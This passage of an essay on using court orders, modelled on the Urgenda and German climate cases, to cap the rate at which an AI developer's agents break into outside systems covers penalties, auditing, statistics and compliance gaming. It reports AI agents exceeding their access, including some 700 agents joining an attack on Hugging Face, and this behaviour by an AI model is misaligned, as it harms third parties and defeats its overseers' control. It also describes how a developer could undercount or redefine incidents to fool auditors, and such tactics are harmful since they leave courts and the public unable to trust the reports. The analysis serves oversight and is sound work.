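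Existing law supports some of these clauses much better than others. The addressee, the deadlines and the freedom to choose the means are the easiest to defend, since the Urgenda order had all three and rested on a general rule, Article 3:296 of the Dutch Civil Code. Dutch judges can also attach a penalty payment to such an order if the claimant asks for one. The Brussels judges postponed their decision on a penalty until they had seen Belgium's emissions for 2022 to 2024. In California, a company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can face a civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, so the total would be large only if the court counted each break-in as a separate violation.

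Existing law partly supports the clauses on proof and revision. American courts often appoint monitors to supervise a company for years, and California law lets judges modify an injunction when the facts change materially. Dutch judges appoint experts to help them reach a decision but rarely supervise a defendant afterwards, so a Dutch order would more naturally require the company to hire the auditor itself. A final Dutch judgment is also hard to reopen, which is a good reason to include the revision clause in the original order.

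The metric and the baseline have much weaker support. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require incident reports, but these do not have to include the number of tasks a developer's agents carried out. The claimant would have to get both figures from the company's logs. This is possible because Dutch rules of evidence have, since 2025, given a party with a sufficient interest a right to see specified records, although the company would probably plead trade secrets.

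Nothing in current law supports the 25% figure, so unless the company had promised that cut, a judge would have no better reason to choose 25% than 10% or 90%. The claimant should therefore draft clause 4 in two versions. The main version orders the 25% cut, and the fallback gives the company three months to publish its own dated limits, all below 40 per million, with reasons that the court can review. The fallback leaves the other clauses almost unchanged and lets the judge grant a useful order without having to defend a percentage on appeal.

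## Whether such orders are obeyed and can be checked

The Dutch government met the target in the Urgenda ruling, though by less than the measurement's margin of error, and the German parliament met the Neubauer deadline eighteen months early. Neither court had threatened a penalty. An AI developer might be less willing to comply, and a judge would find it harder to tell whether it had done so.

### The Dutch result for 2020

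Dutch emissions in 2020 were 164 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 25.5% below the 1990 level, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022). The order allowed up to 165.4 million tonnes.

For more than a year after the deadline, the Dutch government could not be sure whether it had met the court's 25% target. The official estimate of the emissions cut was 24.5% in March 2021, which suggested that it had failed, but rose to 25.4% that September and 25.5% in February 2022 (Statistics Netherlands, *Urgenda target*, 2022). Statisticians also revise the whole series back to 1990 every year, so a later calculation could still put the cut below 25%. In *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, Mayer (2023) used the official margin of error to calculate a 69% chance that the Netherlands had actually met the target.

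Emissions fell by 16 million tonnes in 2020 alone. Power stations emitted nearly 9 million tonnes less than in 2019, mainly because they burned less coal. Transport emitted 4.5 million tonnes less, largely because people stayed at home during the pandemic, and warm weather cut heating emissions by about 1.5 million tonnes. The government beat its target by only about 1.1 million tonnes, so it might have missed the target without the warm weather. If transport and heating emissions had stayed at their 2019 levels, the cut would have been about 23%.

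Emissions rose again in 2021, to 23.9% below the 1990 level by the first estimate, in Statistics Netherlands' *Greenhouse gas emissions 2.1 percent higher in 2021* (2022), or 24.9% by a later figure in NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023). The district court had set a target only for the end of 2020, but the government assumed it also applied afterwards. In autumn 2021 its analysts saw a risk of emissions exceeding the limit until 2025 (Abels-van Overveld, Blomjous and colleagues (2021), in *Netherlands Climate and Energy Outlook 2021*). They were too pessimistic, as the cut reached 32% in 2022 and 37% in 2024, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Decrease in greenhouse gas emissions levelled off in 2024* (2025).

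### What the government did to comply

The government had to start complying in 2015, but Mayer found that it took no measures until 2019. It then closed the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam five years early, added €1.2 billion to a subsidy for renewable energy and extended a waste tax to imported waste. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* also lists a cap on emissions from the remaining coal plants, but the cap applied only from 2022.

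Mayer estimates that the three measures reduced Dutch emissions in 2020 by only 1.3 million tonnes, nearly all of it from closing Hemweg, and concludes that the government met the target mostly by luck. But the government met the target by slightly less than 1.3 million tonnes, so without the measures the cut would have been about 24.9%, just short of the required 25%. On Mayer's own figures, the measures may therefore have been necessary for the state to comply, even though they did little for the climate.

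The measures did even less to reduce global emissions. Imported electricity replaced much of Hemweg's output, and Britain buried some of the waste that Dutch plants would otherwise have burned. Mayer expects the measures to add 0.3 million tonnes to global emissions between 2020 and 2029. That estimate equals only about 0.2% of one year's Dutch emissions and depends on disputed assumptions about the European carbon market, so it is fairer to say the global effect was close to zero.

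Mayer argues more broadly that a court-ordered target with a short deadline encourages governments to choose quick measures that move emissions abroad. The Dutch experience supports this, although the state had already let almost four years pass.

The outcome also depended on factors that no government controls. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that emissions fluctuate mainly because of fuel and carbon prices, winter temperatures, wind and sunshine. In 2020 several of these factors helped the government, which had acted late. An AI developer could similarly meet a court-ordered target because its customers happened to ask for fewer risky tasks.

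### Germany changed its law, then changed it again

The German parliament amended the Climate Change Act on 24 June 2021, eight weeks after the court published its ruling. The new law required emissions cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and climate neutrality by 2045. It also set the schedule the court had asked for, with a target for each year between 2030 and 2040, rising from 67% in 2031. International IDEA notes that the complainants still thought the targets too weak.

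In 2024 parliament kept the percentages but loosened the rules for meeting them. Until then, each sector had a binding annual limit. If transport exceeded its limit, for example, the transport ministry had three months to propose an immediate programme. Now the government has to act only if projections show, two years in a row, that total emissions for 2021 to 2030 will be too high.

In 2025 the government's council of climate experts found that existing measures could keep Germany within the ten-year emissions total but would narrowly miss the 65% target for 2030, according to a Bundestag document. The 2024 rules do not require the government to respond to such a miss.

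On 29 January 2026, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that the government's 2023 climate programme was inadequate, in a case brought by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe. White & Case's *Climate litigation in German federal courts* reports that the government must add measures which, on sound projections, together guarantee the 65% emissions cut. The government may choose the measures. The court treated the national targets as binding, so it did not need to derive a number from the constitution (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023*, 2026).

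This is the best evidence for target-setting orders. The Constitutional Court had refused to choose a percentage, but once parliament put one in a statute, another claimant could enforce it. An AI developer's self-imposed limit could be enforced this way only if the original order made it binding, because a company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

More challenges appear to be pending before the Constitutional Court. Greenpeace and Germanwatch, with over 54,000 co-claimants, filed a constitutional complaint against the 2024 amendment (Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024)). Four young tenants and Deutsche Umwelthilfe have challenged a new buildings law that, they say, allows fossil-fuel heating for decades (Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*). On 30 November 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe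 gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reported another complaint, by the environmental association BUND and others who had won in 2021, against three laws.

### The sanctions behind the orders

Dutch judges long saw no need for penalties against the state because they expected it to obey. When the first estimates of the 2020 emissions cut fell short of the target, Urgenda announced that it would go back to court and let the judge set the size of any penalty (Urgenda's *Nieuwsbrief juni 2021* (2021)). A month later, *Motie van het lid Boucke c.s* (Boucke, 2021) asked the government to do its utmost to avoid having to pay one. Urgenda did not go back to court, and the final figures then showed that the state had met the target.

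*De dwangsom in het algemeen belang?* (Hanrath, Nilwik and Stolk, 2025) cites estimates that an effective penalty in Urgenda would have had to be between €100 million and €2 billion. It also describes a January 2025 court order that the Dutch state pay Greenpeace €10 million if the state fails to reduce nitrogen pollution enough by 2030, which seems to be the first penalty against the state in a public-interest case of this kind. Judges now have less reason to rely on the state to obey, because it announced in a case about Schiphol airport that it would not carry out an order for stricter noise limits.

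The German Constitutional Court cannot fine parliament, but it can decide how its rulings take effect. In 1998, after parliament failed to carry out an earlier ruling on pay for civil servants with three or more children, the court set a new deadline and specified the amount that would apply if parliament missed it. The court could have written a similar fallback into a later climate ruling, but it would have had to choose a number, which it had avoided doing.

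Ordinary German administrative courts can fine an authority up to €10,000 at a time. Bavaria still refused to obey a court order to plan for diesel bans in Munich, and paid a €4,000 fine into its own budget.

Penalties should work better against a company, because its owners lose the money. Dutch judges usually set the amount high enough that obeying the order costs the company less than paying the penalty. The company owes the money as soon as it breaches the order, but the judge can reduce or cancel the penalty if compliance turns out to be impossible. The money goes to the claimant, who does not have to spend it on the cause behind the lawsuit. Hanrath and colleagues ask whether campaign groups that seek large penalties should therefore meet stricter conditions for suing. So far, courts have applied the lighter rules meant for claims with very little money at stake, even where the penalty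 was €10 million.

A Dutch claimant might struggle to collect penalties from a Californian developer, because California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. The claimant would probably have to seize the developer's assets in Europe. An American judge can enforce an injunction more directly, by holding a company that disobeys in contempt of court and fining it daily until it complies.

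### Who would check an AI developer

Urgenda could rely on a public emissions inventory, but an AI developer holds most of the evidence. A court would first have to order the company to keep complete logs of what its agents did. An independent auditor would then need access to the logs and to the people who understand them. If the company disputed the auditor's count, the judge could appoint an expert to examine the disputed cases.

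Even a strong mandate does not guarantee a monitor access to a company's documents. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, an American court placed it under an independent monitor for three years. The monitor, Larry Thompson, reported disagreements over documents that the company had withheld on grounds of privacy and legal privilege. A court issuing an AI order should specify in advance who will decide such disputes and how quickly.

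Three American state laws already provide some of what a court would need. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the terms of the New York law, and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audit terms.

| Law | In force | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
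| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 |

These laws would help a claimant less than the table suggests. California mostly defines a reportable incident by deaths, injuries or an increased risk of catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. The whistleblower rules may be more useful, since an employee can reveal that the company has miscounted.

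New York's $1 million fine would hardly deter a large developer, since it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, but they would come too late for a claimant who won an order in 2027. An audit of whether a company follows its own framework would also not measure a failure rate unless the framework included one.

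### Telling an improvement from chance

The sample order required the rate of break-ins to fall from 40 to 30 per million tasks within a year. Even an auditor who had full access and counted every break-in correctly could confirm that fall only if the company's agents carried out enough tasks.

If break-ins are independent of one another, a count of *n* typically varies by about √*n* (its standard deviation) through chance alone. The standard deviation of the difference between two counts *a* and *b* is √(*a* + *b*).

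| | One million tasks a year | Ten million tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins before and after | 40 and 30 | 400 and 300 |
| Difference | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | √70 ≈ 8.4 | √700 ≈ 26.5 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Chance of a gap this large if nothing changed | 23% | about 1 in 6,400 |

Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard deviations before they rule out chance. With one million tasks a year, a company that had changed nothing would see a gap of ten or more, in either direction, almost one year in four. With ten million, chance would not plausibly explain a fall from 40 to 30 per million. The auditor would need about 5.5 million tasks each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

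The order must also state which side gets the benefit of any remaining doubt about whether the target was met. The Dutch government met its target on the central estimate, but there was a 31% chance that it had really missed. If the judges had required 95% confidence, the government would have needed a measured cut of about 26.7%. A court that gave an AI developer the benefit of the doubt might find a breach only if the auditor counted more than 328 break-ins in ten million tasks. A developer with a true rate of 33 break-ins per million tasks would then pass nearly half the time.

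The calculation is too optimistic if failures come in groups. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which should not count as 700 independent events. If break-ins typically came in groups of ten, the standard deviation of the difference between 400 and 300 break-ins would rise to about 84. The difference would again be only 1.2 standard deviations, so ten million tasks would provide no more evidence than one million did before. The order could define each group as a single incident, but the company would then have a reason to describe separate failures as one group.

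### How a company could fake compliance

The easiest way for a developer to reduce its recorded break-ins from 40 to 30 is to miss a quarter of them. This could happen without fraud if the developer weakened its monitoring to save money, or stopped recording what agents do in internal tests.

An auditor can estimate how many incidents the company has missed by searching the same logs independently. Suppose the company reports 300 break-ins and the auditor finds 200, of which 150 are also on the company's list. The company caught 75% of the break-ins the auditor found. If it caught the same share of all break-ins, the true total is 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400, and nothing has improved. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method fails if some break-ins are too well hidden for either search to find, so the auditor should also collect reports from victims, like the one from Hugging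 Face that alerted OpenAI.

A company could also lower its rate by changing the mix of tasks. Suppose that 200,000 of its million tasks involve access to outside networks and that these cause all 40 break-ins. If the company adds 333,000 harmless tasks, the rate falls to 30 per million, but there are still 40 break-ins. The sample order therefore requires the same mix as in the baseline year. To enforce that, the auditor, not the company, would have to sort tasks by risk, then measure the rate in each category and weight the results by the baseline shares.

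Redefining a task would be even simpler. If the developer splits every job into two tasks, it halves the rate of break-ins per task without changing anything its agents do. The court could instead set the target per hour of agent activity, but a faster model does more in an hour, so that target would also need adjusting.

A developer could also move risky work elsewhere, since the sample order covers subsidiaries but not an outside contractor that runs tests for the developer. The Dutch government had a similar opportunity, because none of the Urgenda judgments specified which emissions counted. It used the standard inventory of emissions on Dutch territory, which gave 164 million tonnes for 2020. Statistics Netherlands also calculated 199 million tonnes for the Dutch economy, including its ships and aircraft, and about 227 million for everything Dutch residents consumed. The standard method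 was reasonable, but it let the government count a switch to imported electricity as a reduction. An AI order should name the contractors and test sites it covers.

### A slow court and a fast technology

Urgenda served its summons in November 2013. It won its first order 19 months later, and the final ruling came a little more than six years after the summons. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double about five times in the first period and about 20 times in the second.

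| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda, summons to first order | 19 | 5.3 | 39-fold |
| Urgenda, summons to final ruling | 73 | 20.3 | 1.3 million-fold |
| Sample order, judgment to second limit | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the six-year figure in particular is unrealistic as a prediction. But a claimant might well still be waiting for an initial judgment during the period in the first row. A model named in the summons would probably be obsolete by then, and the developer could argue that evidence about it no longer mattered.

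The third row is a problem even for a claimant who wins quickly. As models take on longer jobs, they have more opportunities per job to break into something. If the rate of break-ins per hour of work stayed the same while jobs became ten times as long, the rate per job would rise about tenfold. The developer could then breach the order even though its agents behaved no worse than before.

Checking compliance could be much faster than in the climate cases. Statisticians needed until February 2022 to finalize the 2020 emissions figure, but an auditor with automated access to logs could count most break-ins within days. Litigation causes most of the delay, which claimants can shorten by asking for an interim order.

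Dutch courts can act within weeks when a case is urgent. Three organisations asked them to stop exports of F-35 fighter parts to Israel, and the first hearing took place in December 2023. The claimants lost at first, but ten weeks after the hearing an appeal court ordered the state to halt the exports. At the pace METR estimates, AI time horizons would grow by about 60% in ten weeks. In October 2025 the Supreme Court replaced the ruling with an order to reassess the export licence within six weeks. The claimants therefore had temporary protection long before the courts settled the legal question.

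A judge considering an interim order would be more willing to make a developer keep its logs or disconnect a hacking test from the internet than to set a failure rate, because setting one takes expert evidence and time. Interim orders also carry a financial risk for claimants, which gives them a reason to seek orders that cost the developer little. In the Netherlands, a claimant who enforces an interim order and later loses the case is normally liable for the defendant's losses. A small campaign group could not afford to compensate a developer for months of delay to a major model. American courts usually require private claimants to provide security against such losses.

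For a longer order, the judge would need to provide for revisions. The sample order lets either side ask for changes, but a contested request could take months. Setting a timetable in advance would be faster. The auditor would measure the rate for every new model before release and at least every three months afterwards. The order could also include a formula that adjusts the limit when typical tasks become longer. The parties would then return to court only if they disagreed about the formula, and the old limit would apply until the disagreement was resolved.
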